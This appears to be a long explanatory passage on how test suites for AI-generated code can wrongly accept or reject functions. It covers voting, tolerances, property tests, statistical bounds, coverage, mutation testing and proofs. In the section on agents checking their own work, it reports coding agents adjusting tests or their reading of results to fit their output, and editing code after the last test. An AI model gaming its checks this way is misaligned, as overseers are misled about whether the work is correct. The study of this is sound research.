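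Voting helps only if the programs make different mistakes. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* removed near copies before choosing eight solutions per problem, since a copied program gives the same wrong output as the original.

Solutions written by one model are riskier because they may all misread the task in the same way. *X-Coder* (2026) measures this on 500 contest problems with verified answers, using 20 test cases from each. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model wrote several solutions per problem, and the most common output became the expected one. With eight solutions, 5.27% of the expected outputs were wrong. The paper calls this a "false-positive rate", a third meaning of the phrase. Accuracy improved with more solutions.

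The number of suites affected by a 5.27% error rate depends on how the errors are distributed. If they were independent, about two-thirds of the 20-case suites would contain at least one wrong answer. If they were all concentrated in a few badly misread problems, only about one suite in 20 would. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since a misreading tends to affect many inputs at once.

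More votes can't settle what an ambiguous task means. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating which source has the authority to resolve disagreements, and warns against treating agreement between models as the truth. For a generated function, that source should be the task statement or, if the statement doesn't settle the question, the person who wrote it.

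### The same calculation in higher precision

For numerical functions, a grader can repeat the calculation with more digits, as Nguyen and colleagues did to measure rounding errors. Calculating with exact fractions gives the correct variance, 2/3, for the three numbers just above a billion on which the one-pass formula returned 0.

Calculating expected outputs with extra digits removes rounding errors but not other errors. For example, statisticians use two definitions of variance, one dividing by the number of values and the other by one less than that. For 1, 2 and 3, the first gives 2/3 and the second gives 1, so a reference that uses the wrong definition will be wrong even if it calculates the result to 50 digits.

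The reference also has to start from the same input as the function being tested. The double closest to 0.1 is not exactly 0.1, so a reference that reads the text "0.1" as an exact decimal starts from a slightly different number than a function that receives the double. The difference is usually negligible, but it can dominate the result when large terms nearly cancel.

### Properties of a correct output

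A grader can sometimes check an output without knowing the right answer. A property-based test draws many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each output. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting function as an example. The function's output must be in ascending order, but a function that drops some of the elements can pass that check. If a second check requires the output to have exactly the same elements as the input, only the correctly sorted list passes both.

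Few functions have such a short and complete list of properties. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on using language models to judge program outputs, suggests checking that any year a leap-year function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. It also suggests running the function twice on the same year and comparing the answers. This is a metamorphic relation, a check that compares related runs, but nearly every function would pass it. The table uses the first check and adds two stronger ones.

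| Function | Leap years are all divisible by 4 | Same answer 400 years later | 97 leap years in every 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | passes | passes | fails, with 0 |
| Always true | fails | passes | fails, with 400 |
| Divisible by 4 | passes | passes | fails, with 100 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | passes | passes | fails, with 96 |
| Full rule, but with 1900 and 2300 in place of 2000 and 2400 | passes | passes | passes |
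| Full rule | passes | passes | passes |

The fifth function repeats its mistake every 400 years, so it passes all three checks even though it gets half of all century years wrong. Properties like these are most useful alongside a reference solution, because they can also expose errors in the reference. A property can be wrong too. For example, a tester who believed that every fourth year was a leap year would write one that a correct function fails.

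### Order and multiple answers

Even with the right expected output, a suite can compare it with the function's output incorrectly. An exact match is appropriate when only one output is correct. If the task allows a list in any order, an exact match rejects valid answers, so graders often compare the two lists as sets.

HumanEval's task 58 asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order, so comparing outputs as sets would wrongly accept ChatGPT's [8, 1, 6] when the expected output is [1, 6, 8]. Sets also ignore repetition, so [1, 1, 2] would match [1, 2]. If repetition matters and order doesn't, the grader should sort both lists before comparing them.

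Many tasks allow answers that differ in more than order. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in HardTests needed a special comparison function, which they had GPT-4o write. Suppose a function must return any two numbers in a list that add up to 9. For [1, 4, 5, 8], it could return either 1 and 8 or 4 and 5. The grader should check that both numbers come from the list and that they add up to 9. A grader that checked only the sum would accept 2 and 7. If the function may also report that no pair exists, the grader needs some way to confirm this, or a function that always reports that there is no pair would pass.

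Contest organisers call a program that does this a special judge. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for solving contest problems, has a model write one, with separate instructions for problems with one valid answer and problems with several. In both cases, the judge must check the output directly instead of comparing it with a reference. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves out every problem that needs a special judge. That makes grading more consistent, but the results don't cover a kind of problem that makes up a quarter of HardTests.

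### Numerical tolerance

A grader who allows for rounding usually accepts an output if

|output − expected| ≤ A + R × |expected|

where A is the absolute tolerance and R is the relative tolerance. This is the rule in `isclose`, a function in the Python library NumPy. The relative part grows with the expected value. The absolute part matters when the expected value is zero, since the relative part then allows no error at all.

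*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) has 33 tasks related to the finite element method, which predicts how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. One test applies a force of 100 newtons to the free end of a two-metre beam. The end should move by FL³/(3EI), where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness of the material, and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. With the test's values, this comes to 1/31,500 of a metre, or about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ m.

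The second moment of area, I, has one value for vertical bending and another for sideways bending. One of the benchmark's wrong functions swaps them. The table shows how that function and three others would be graded under three different tolerances.

| Function | Error in metres | A = 10⁻⁴, R = 0 | A = 0, R = 10⁻⁶ | A = 0, R = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, double precision | below 10⁻¹⁷ | accepts | accepts | accepts |
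| Correct, single precision | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Values of I swapped | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Always zero | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The first tolerance is larger than the answer, so even a function that always returns zero passes. The last tolerance rejects a correct function because the function stores its result in single precision. That rejection is wrong unless the task requires double precision.

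Mohammadzadeh and colleagues set R to 10⁻⁹ in this test and leave A at NumPy's default, 10⁻⁸. Here, A allows an error of about 0.03% of the movement, some 300,000 times what R alone would allow. The test still catches the swapped values. But if the force were 0.01 newtons, the end would move by only 3 × 10⁻⁹ m, and a function that returned zero would pass. It is safer to calculate the permitted error for the actual expected values than to judge the tolerance by R and A alone.

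FEM-Bench grades a model's function by running it on several inputs and comparing every number in the output with the reference solution's. Any mismatch fails the function. One task asks for a beam's stiffness matrix, a 12 × 12 table that relates forces to movements, and has four inputs of seven numbers each. Two of the seven are values of I, which describe how the cross-section's shape resists bending in each direction, and they differ in all four inputs. If every beam had a square cross-section, the two values would be equal and a function that swapped them would pass.

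### When a model checks its own work

FEM-Bench also has models write tests. A test earns credit only if it accepts the reference solution and rejects every wrong function assigned to it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) added 17 harder tasks to the benchmark and found that the model best at writing functions was not the best at writing tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct function in 87.1% of attempts, the highest of 15 models, but on average only 49.9% of its tests earned credit. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test score, 82.6%.

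The researchers then let six models run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. Of 926 submissions, 249 (27%) failed the benchmark's checks. Three other models labelled the weaknesses in how the original models had tested each failed submission, and a fourth settled disagreements.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| Covered too few kinds of input or output | 73.1% |
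| Relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Shared an error or unchecked assumption with the function | 28.5% |
| Agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the function after its last test | 6.0% |
| Too lenient to detect a meaningful error | 4.4% |

Many failures had more than one weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter and calculated its expected results from the same misreading, so its function passed its own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. GPT-5.6 Luna set an absolute tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed.

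The percentages are rough, since the three models gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. The study also doesn't measure how often successful submissions had the same weaknesses. But the failures support the study's conclusion that passing an agent's own tests is not sufficient evidence of correctness.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried using a second agent as the tester, which could run the function but not see its source code. With Astra as programmer and Fable as tester, 6 of 85 submissions failed, compared with 10 when the roles were reversed. In one run, Fable's first function matched a known exact solution to about 10⁻¹¹ but failed 7 of Astra's 15 tests. Astra later shifted the object's whole boundary by a fixed amount, which should have moved the interior by the same amount but didn't. That result led Fable to find an incorrect derivative in its code.

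A separate tester looks promising, but the researchers never ran Fable or Astra as a single agent with the same tools, so some of the improvement may come simply from being able to run and revise the code.

### False alarms from property tests

Model-written tests can also fail correct code. Naziri and colleagues used two tools, both running Claude Opus 5, to write property tests for ten established programs, including PyTorch, the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. Agentic-PBT reads the program's code, runs the tests it writes and revises any that appear to have raised a false alarm. Proptest-AI works from the documentation and never runs its tests. Two of the researchers examined 30 randomly chosen failures from each tool.

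| Tool | Tests written | Distinct failures | Real among 30 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-PBT | 2,352 | 627 | 9 (30%) | 17% to 48% |
| Proptest-AI | 6,853 | 1,298 | 4 (13%) | 5% to 30% |

The samples are too small to show that Agentic-PBT is more reliable. For both tools, though, most of the sampled failures were false alarms caused by incorrect expectations, including expectations about behaviour that the documentation leaves open.

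These shares depend on how many bugs the programs have. Mature programs have relatively few, so false alarms make up more of the failures. The same tests would probably produce a smaller share of false alarms on freshly generated functions, which are wrong more often.

A failed property test is still worth investigating. In a longer search with Agentic-PBT, a model filtered the failures, and the researchers read and reproduced the ones they reported. Of the 180 reports, developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest were pending. All but 24 concerned wrong results, which a test can't detect without an oracle.

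One of the tests was for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent wrote its own 92-line version of the scheduling rules and compared the two programs' outputs. The outputs differed for a job set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, because cronie also listed midnight on Monday. The manual, which defines what the schedule means, showed that cronie was wrong.

### Correct functions that fail

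A function has to pass every test case, so an extra test case can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. For a fixed set of functions, adding test cases can therefore never raise the false acceptance rate or lower the false rejection rate.

Even a small error rate per test case can make a large suite reject many correct functions. If each test case independently had a 0.1% chance of failing a correct function, a suite of 10 would reject 1% of correct functions and a suite of 764 would reject 53%. In practice, errors cluster in certain tasks, so a larger suite may leave most tasks unaffected and make a few impossible to pass.

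The quality of the expected outputs and comparisons can matter more than the number of tests. He et al. measured how often three collections of tests rejected correct programs, averaging the rates over four difficulty levels. They had to reconstruct the CodeContests tests for some problems.

| Source of the correct programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21% | 14% | 8% |
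| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| People | 19% | 14% | 7% |

HardTests had the lowest false rejection rate in every row, and in most comparisons it also accepted fewer wrong programs. Better tests can therefore reduce both kinds of error, which simply adding tests to an existing suite can't do.

On the easiest problems, the share of GPT-4o's correct programs that HardTests rejected fell from 1.46% to 0.95% after He and colleagues added more tests. This share could not have fallen if they ran the same programs on the old tests plus the new ones, so something else must have changed, perhaps the programs' running times.

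*Large Language Monkeys* reports 35 CodeContests suites that rejected solutions listed as correct. Some of these suites accepted only one of several valid outputs, so a correct function could fail by returning a different one. If a suite had five such inputs, each with two equally likely valid outputs, a correct function would pass one time in 32.

The causes of false rejection call for different remedies:

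| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Wrong expected output | Compare independent solutions and check disputed answers against the task statement |
| Invalid input | Run a validity check based on the statement |
| Behaviour the statement leaves open | Drop the input or clarify the statement |
| Several valid answers | Check the answer itself |
| Tolerance too tight | Try correct solutions that calculate the result in different ways |
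| Infinite or undefined values counted as failures | Compare them with the reference's output |
| Verdict varies between runs | Repeat the test on a known correct solution |

The last problem affected 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, according to *Large Language Monkeys*.

Running the reference solution on its own suite finds few of these errors, because a reference that supplied the expected outputs will nearly always match them. Correct solutions by other people are a better test, but when one fails, the cause may be unclear, as Chambon and colleagues found with their new CodeContests tests. They kept a generated test only if human solutions agreed on its output, and 2,723 of 12,275 problems remained after all their filtering.

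False rejections matter most for strong models. If 95% of a model's functions are correct and the suite wrongly rejects 8% of those, the model's score falls by 7.6 percentage points, while wrongly accepted functions could add back at most 5.

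## Deciding how many inputs are enough

Each test case takes time to run and may contain a mistake that makes correct functions fail, so a grader has to limit how many it uses. If the inputs are random, the grader can calculate which failure rates a given number of passes makes unlikely.

### What a run of passes rules out

Suppose a function is wrong on a share p of inputs, and a grader draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. Each input has a 1 − p chance of missing the error, so the chance that all n miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, that chance is 90% for one input, 35% for ten and 0.5% for fifty.

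The grader doesn't know a function's failure rate p, but can estimate an upper limit for it when the function passes all n inputs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any function with a higher failure rate had less than a 5% chance of passing all n inputs.

| Random inputs passed (n) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
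|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 764 | 0.39% | 0.39% |

The last column is a shortcut called the rule of three, which works for larger n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

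In *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, Voas, Voas and Miller price insurance using the exact formula, which they credit to the computer scientist Dick Hamlet. If a failure would cost $1 million, an insurer relying on the 95% bound would charge about $30,000, before any profit, to cover a single run of a program that had passed 100 random tests. If the program had passed 1,000 tests, the price would still be about $3,000.

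Higher confidence requires more tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates that 4,602 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used extensive random testing to support a similar claim about the reactor's protection software.

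The 95% is the minimum chance that 100 random inputs will expose a function whose failure rate is 3% or more. It doesn't mean that a function with 100 passes has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 3%, because that chance also depends on what the grader knew beforehand. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) therefore combines the results of random tests with prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail.

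For a generated function, the prior can come from the model's track record. Suppose 90% of a model's leap-year functions are correct and the other 10% check only whether the year is divisible by 4. The wrong functions fail on 0.75% of years, so 47% of them would pass a test of 100 random years, and about 5% of all passing functions would be wrong. If half of the model's functions were correct and the other half had this error, 32% of the passing ones would be wrong. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the prior.

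### Random years and the year 1900

The same formula also gives the number of random inputs a grader needs for a 95% chance of catching an error with a known failure rate. Here are the results for the three wrong leap-year functions, if every year in the 400-year cycle is equally likely.

| Function | Failure rate | Random years needed | One year that catches it for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 303 in 400 | 3 | 2023 |
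| Divisible by 4 | 3 in 400 | 398 | 1900 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 in 400 | 1,197 | 2000 |

The second row assumes that years can repeat. Without repeats, 253 years would be enough, but a grader willing to test that many might as well test all 400 and catch all three errors for certain.

A single well-chosen year replaces hundreds of random ones, but only because someone thought of century years. Testing 1900 doesn't reveal the third function's error, because that function handles 1900 correctly. Passing random inputs limits how common any remaining error can be, even one that nobody thought of, but random inputs often miss rare errors. A suite should therefore include chosen inputs for the mistakes a grader can imagine and random inputs for the rest.

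*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these two approaches debug testing and operational testing. In operational testing, the inputs follow the distribution expected in real use. The paper compares the two by how reliable a program is after its developers fix whatever the tests find, and it shows cases in which each is better. Debug testing can do worse when many of the failures it finds hardly ever occur in use.

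For example, testing a leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4 on the year 1900 would not help users of a program that handles only the birth years of people alive today. The rare failure still counts, though, if the grade is meant to show whether the function meets its task statement.

### Conditions for the upper bound

The upper bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of a program that processes radar signals. Real signals have a structure that almost no random input has, so uniformly random tests may never include anything the program will receive in use. KernelBench's experiment with 100 inputs per kernel has the same limit, since all the inputs came from one generator.

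The inputs also have to be independent. Most of HumanEval+'s test cases are variations on about 30 seed inputs per task, so the 0.39% bound in the table doesn't apply to a function that passes all 764. If each family of variations were only as informative as a single input, the bound would be 9.5%.

Bishop and colleagues add that the bound holds only if the oracle is perfect. If the oracle detects only half of the wrong outputs, the bound roughly doubles, because 100 inputs then catch no more errors than 50 would with a perfect oracle.

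Finally, the function must not have been fitted to the tests. Hamlet suggests imagining the programmer as an antagonist who knows the tests and adjusts the program to pass them. Choosing a function by its test results can have a similar effect, even without bad intent. Suppose a model writes 20 functions that each fail on 3% of inputs, independently of one another. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing all 100 random inputs, but the chance that at least one passes is 62%. A grader who keeps a function because it passed should test it again on new random inputs before calculating a bound.

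Hand-picked suites don't meet these conditions, because nobody drew the inputs from a distribution. For a function that passed on the eight leap years chosen earlier, the formula would give an upper bound of 31%, which is far too pessimistic for a suite that catches every mistake its author could think of. It would give the same 31% for the ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged, if that kernel were tested on eight arrays of positive numbers. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing provides no technically defensible estimate of reliability, however good it is at finding errors.

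### When a finite number of inputs settles the matter

A grader who can test every possible input, as in the leap-year task, doesn't need statistics. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take a little over an hour. If the oracle is right and the output depends only on the input, a function that passes on every input is correct. Bishop and colleagues consider cases where every input can be tested very rare.

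A few inputs can also be enough if the grader knows what form the function takes. Suppose the correct function and the generated one are both polynomials of degree at most d, meaning that they contain no power of x higher than xᵈ. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than d points. If the two functions agree at d + 1 points, they must therefore be the same. For example, x² and 3x − 2 agree at 1 and 2, so any third input will distinguish them, such as 3, where they give 9 and 7.

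Boundary inputs can be just as decisive. Suppose a postage function charges one rate up to some whole number of grams and a higher rate above it. If it correctly charges the lower rate at 100 grams and the higher rate at 101, the change must come at 100, so these two test cases are enough to show that the function is correct for every weight.

In both examples, the grader has to know the form of both the generated function and the right answer. A model asked for x² could write a function that returns x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is right at 1, 2 and 3 and wrong everywhere else. The grader can rule this out by reading the code if it is short and only adds and multiplies. For arbitrary code, no finite number of tests is enough. Hamlet mentions exceptions only for restricted programming languages and for cases where the tester knows what form the correct program must take.

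Hamlet proposed a formula for the probability that a program has no failures, which would not require knowing how people use the program. He adapted it from learning theory, where it limits how often undiscovered kinds of outcome can occur. But a limit on how often failures occur doesn't show that there are none. For example, a function that is wrong on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests.

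### Cutting 764 test cases to 16

Large suites usually contain many test cases that catch the same wrong functions. In the first leap-year table, 2100 catches the always-true function and the one that checks only divisibility by 4, and 2000 catches the one that excludes every century year. If those are the only mistakes that matter, a grader can drop the other two years, 2023 and 2024.

Liu and colleagues reduced HumanEval+ in this way to save running time. They listed what the smaller suite had to preserve, then used a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the test case that covers the most items still uncovered. The list contained three kinds of item:

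- every branch of the reference solution that the full suite ran
- every mutant that the full suite caught, a mutant being a copy of the reference solution with one small deliberate error
- every wrong function written by other models that the full suite caught

When they graded a model, they left its own wrong functions off the list, because a grader wouldn't have a new model's functions in advance.

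The reduced suite averages 16.1 test cases per task, but only six or seven of these are new because the rest are HumanEval's original tests. GPT-4 wrote 20 functions that passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+, and its scores on the smaller suites show how many of the 20 each suite caught.

| What the suite preserves | Test cases per task | Caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 0 |
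| Branches | 11.3 | 4 |
| Mutants caught | 11.4 | 9 |
| Other models' wrong functions caught | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 20 |

Other models' mistakes were by far the best guide to GPT-4's. The full reduced suite missed three of GPT-4's 20 functions and three of ChatGPT's 16, but none of StarCoder's eight. These counts are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because many of the models used for selection were weaker than GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and stronger models may make mistakes that weaker ones never get far enough to make.

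A new kind of mistake could therefore slip through. For example, a function that returns true only for years divisible by 400 passes on both 2100 and 2000. The four-year suite would catch it with 2024, but the two-year suite no longer includes that year. It is safer to use a reduced suite for quick checks and the full one for final grades, especially when the model is unlike those used to select the inputs. The small suite is faster to run, and a person can also check its 16 expected outputs by hand.

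Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use linear algebra to put an upper limit on how many test cases are needed to catch a known set of wrong programs. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test case, and enter 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Every other column is a weighted sum of the columns in this set, so a program with only zeros in the set has zeros everywhere. The test cases in the set therefore catch every wrong program that the whole suite catches.

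The three wrong leap-year functions have a rank of 3, although two years are enough to catch them. The rank is therefore only an upper limit on the number of inputs needed, but it can be surprisingly low. For each of the 877 contest problems in their benchmark, TC-Bench, Luo and colleagues selected as many wrong programs as the rank. The mean rank is 10.7, so about 11 well-chosen test cases per problem, on average, would have caught every wrong program in the pool they selected from.

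Finding those test cases without the table is much harder. The best method Luo and colleagues tried, which used a Claude 4 model to write the tests, caught only about 60% of TC-Bench's wrong programs. They had made the set difficult by removing programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests and choosing programs that failed in different ways.

The number of inputs needed also depends on the task. Ten short, directly written inputs were clearly enough for the easiest problems in He and colleagues' comparison. Of the GPT-4o programs that passed them, 1.0% were wrong, and the whole HardTests suite lowered that only to 0.8%. Ten were far too few for the hardest problems, where 53% of the passing programs were wrong and the whole suite lowered the share to 18%. Some of the difference arises because GPT-4o writes more wrong programs for hard problems.

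### Proving a function correct

A proof can cover every input without running the code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 contest problems with Rust solutions and proofs that the verifier Verus can check. Each problem has a specification, whose preconditions define the valid inputs and whose postconditions define what the output must satisfy. If Verus accepts the proof, the code meets the postconditions on every valid input.

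One problem is to find the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted list. The solution finds the first position by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list where the answer could be. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop runs. Here the invariant is that every number before the remaining part is smaller than the target, and every number after it is at least as large. When nothing remains, the target, if it is in the list, must begin at the boundary between these two groups. The proof is the same for a list of three numbers or 100,000.

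Proofs take more work than code. The median solution in VeriContest has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems in a single attempt. When Xie and colleagues gave it correct code and a correct specification, it produced an acceptable proof for only 13.8%. It wrote a correct specification, code and proof together for 6.8%.

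A grader who accepted only functions that GPT-5.5 could prove correct at the first attempt would wrongly reject about 86% of correct ones. A failed attempt may just mean that the model couldn't find a proof. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 48.5% when it could revise its proof for up to ten rounds using Verus's error messages, compared with 20.5% when it made ten independent attempts without feedback.

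Models can also do more with tools and human help than they do in a single attempt. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 solutions and proofs by hand, then used a coding agent for the other 915. If the agent had not finished within 20 minutes, a person stepped in, and the researchers discarded any problem still unsolved after another 20. They also left out problems that needed features Verus doesn't support, including arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, so this method wouldn't work for most of the GPU kernels described earlier. The proofs also don't show that the code is fast enough, which the researchers checked by submitting it to the contest sites.

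Even a valid proof shows only that the code meets the specification, which may not capture the task. In the sorted-list problem, each position should be non-negative, or −1 if the target is absent, but an early specification did not require this. It accepted [−9, −8] as an answer, so a function that returned those positions could have had a valid proof.

Xie and colleagues found this mistake by testing specifications that people had already reviewed. They turned postconditions into programs and ran them on wrong outputs that a complete specification should reject, with a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. The tests exposed 60 incomplete specifications. About 15% of the postconditions couldn't be converted into programs, so people had to check those by reading them.

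## Checking that the suite catches wrong functions

Most generated functions are graded with a test suite because a proof of correctness is rarely available. A pass doesn't show whether the suite would catch a wrong function, but a grader can learn more by testing the suite itself. The ideal measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong functions that pass, but nobody has a complete collection of the wrong functions a model might write. Testers therefore use easier measures, such as how much of the code the test cases run, how many deliberate errors they catch, or how many known wrong solutions they reject.

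### Code coverage and mutants

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing. Testers usually count statements or branches, where a branch is one of the paths a program can take at a condition such as an `if`.

statement coverage = statements that at least one test case runs ÷ all statements that can run

branch coverage = branches that at least one test case takes ÷ all branches

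Suppose a function should charge €2 to post a parcel of up to 100 grams and €3 for a heavier one. A correct version sets the price to 2, changes it to 3 if the weight is more than 100, and returns it. A test at 150 grams runs every statement, but the condition is never false, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test at 50 grams raises coverage to 100%. Yet a function with "at least 100" in place of "more than 100" passes both tests, also with full branch coverage, and overcharges for a parcel of exactly 100 grams.

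Mutation testing, which runs the suite on many mutants of a correct program, would expose this gap.

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one test case ÷ all mutants that behave differently from the original

Five mutants of the postage function might replace "more than" with "at least", "more than" with "less than", 100 with 101, the lower price with €3, and the higher price with €4.

| Weights tested | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
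|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 50% | 2 of 5 |
| 50 and 150 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| 100 and 101 | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |

Coverage also depends on how the programmer laid out the code. The full leap-year rule fits in a single `return` line with no `if`, so a tool that counts jumps between lines would report full coverage after one test on 2024. Coverage can't detect missing code either. If a leap-year function checks only divisibility by 4, tests can reach full coverage without revealing that the century rule is missing.

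Coverage also doesn't depend on the expected outputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a test can reach full branch coverage while checking only that the function doesn't crash. The model-written tests they examined for complex Java functions nearly always included both true and false for Boolean inputs. Where the following inputs were possible, the tests included an empty input in only 39% of cases, a missing value in 35%, and a negative number in 24%.

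The mutation score can understate how good a suite is, because some mutants behave exactly like the original function and no test can catch them. For example, changing 100 to 50 in the leap-year rule has no effect, because any year divisible by both 4 and 50 is also divisible by 100. No general method can identify all such equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. If the tester leaves them in the count, a suite that catches all the others scores only 80% to 95%.

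### Known wrong solutions

A more direct test of a suite is to run it on solutions that are known to be wrong.

detection rate = known wrong solutions that fail at least one test case ÷ all known wrong solutions

For that collection, the false acceptance rate is one minus the detection rate. TestCase-Eval, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, calls the detection rate Cov@N, where N is the number of inputs. Cov@N does not measure code coverage. The benchmark has 500 problems from Codeforces contests held in 2024, with 200 wrong human submissions for each.

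| Who wrote the inputs | 1 input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The two experts attempted only 20 of the problems, so their lead over Qwen3-32B may not be real. The slow growth in the catch rate along each row is more informative. If each of Qwen3-32B's inputs independently caught 50.8% of the wrong submissions, five would catch 97%. They caught 82%, because a wrong submission that passes one input is more likely to pass the next.

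Detection rates on such collections are probably too high. Codeforces labels a submission wrong because one of its tests caught it, so the collection leaves out every wrong submission those tests missed, like the ones the AtCoder audit found.

A suite can get a perfect detection rate or mutation score by rejecting every function, so neither figure means much unless the grader has first checked that correct solutions pass.

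### Reaching an error without noticing it

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coverage and mutation scores are still useful when models write both the code and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for the tasks in four Python benchmarks. Half the programs came from the original task statements and half from versions with deliberate defects, such as missing details. A model then wrote extra tests meant to expose differences between each program and the reference solution.

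| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Generated | 233,300 |
| Gave a different output from the reference solution | 73,785 |
| Differed on at most a quarter of the tests | 30,513 |
| Hardest to expose for each task and model | 6,066 |

The third row leaves out the 43,272 programs that failed more than a quarter of the tests. The paper says almost any test would reveal these programs, which is too strong for many of them, since only about 16% of the 73,785 programs failed more than 99% of the tests.

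Hamidi and colleagues then had a model write a pool of tests for each of the 6,066 faulty programs, averaging about ten tests per program. From each pool they built small suites by picking tests at random and keeping those that raised statement coverage, branch coverage or the mutation score. They stopped adding tests when the suite scored as high as the whole pool, and repeated the process 100 times for each program and measure.

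A test can trigger a fault without detecting it. It triggers the fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's. It detects the fault if the faulty output also differs from the test's expected output. Suppose a leap-year function checks only divisibility by 4, and a test expects it to return true for 1900. The input triggers the fault because 1900 was not a leap year, but the function passes because the test expects the same wrong answer.

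| Suites built to match the pool's | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

These are averages over 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so a benchmark with 91 faults counts as much as one with 3,925. If every fault counts equally, the triggering rates become 37%, 44% and 40%. Either way, the choice of measure made little difference. On one benchmark, none of the three measures did better than picking the same number of tests at random.

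The triggering rates don't apply to a model's wrong functions in general, because the researchers kept only faults that were hard to trigger, and then only the hardest for each task. If the suites had triggered all 43,272 of the discarded faults and a third of the other 30,513, their overall rate would have been about 72%. Even the largest suites were small, because there were only about ten tests to choose from.

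The selection less easily explains why the suites detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the expected outputs. Earlier studies found that a model shown faulty code tends to write tests whose expected outputs match what the code does instead of what the task requires.

One study kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the code, and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description alone. The average detection rate for suites built on mutation scores rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. The best result was for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where the rate rose from 1% to 28.6%.

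The paper reports no change for the suites built on coverage, which is hard to understand. It attributes this to the new tests having the same inputs, but that only explains why coverage stayed the same. New expected outputs should affect detection in any suite that triggers faults. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the repair results are weaker evidence than the large gap between triggering and detection.

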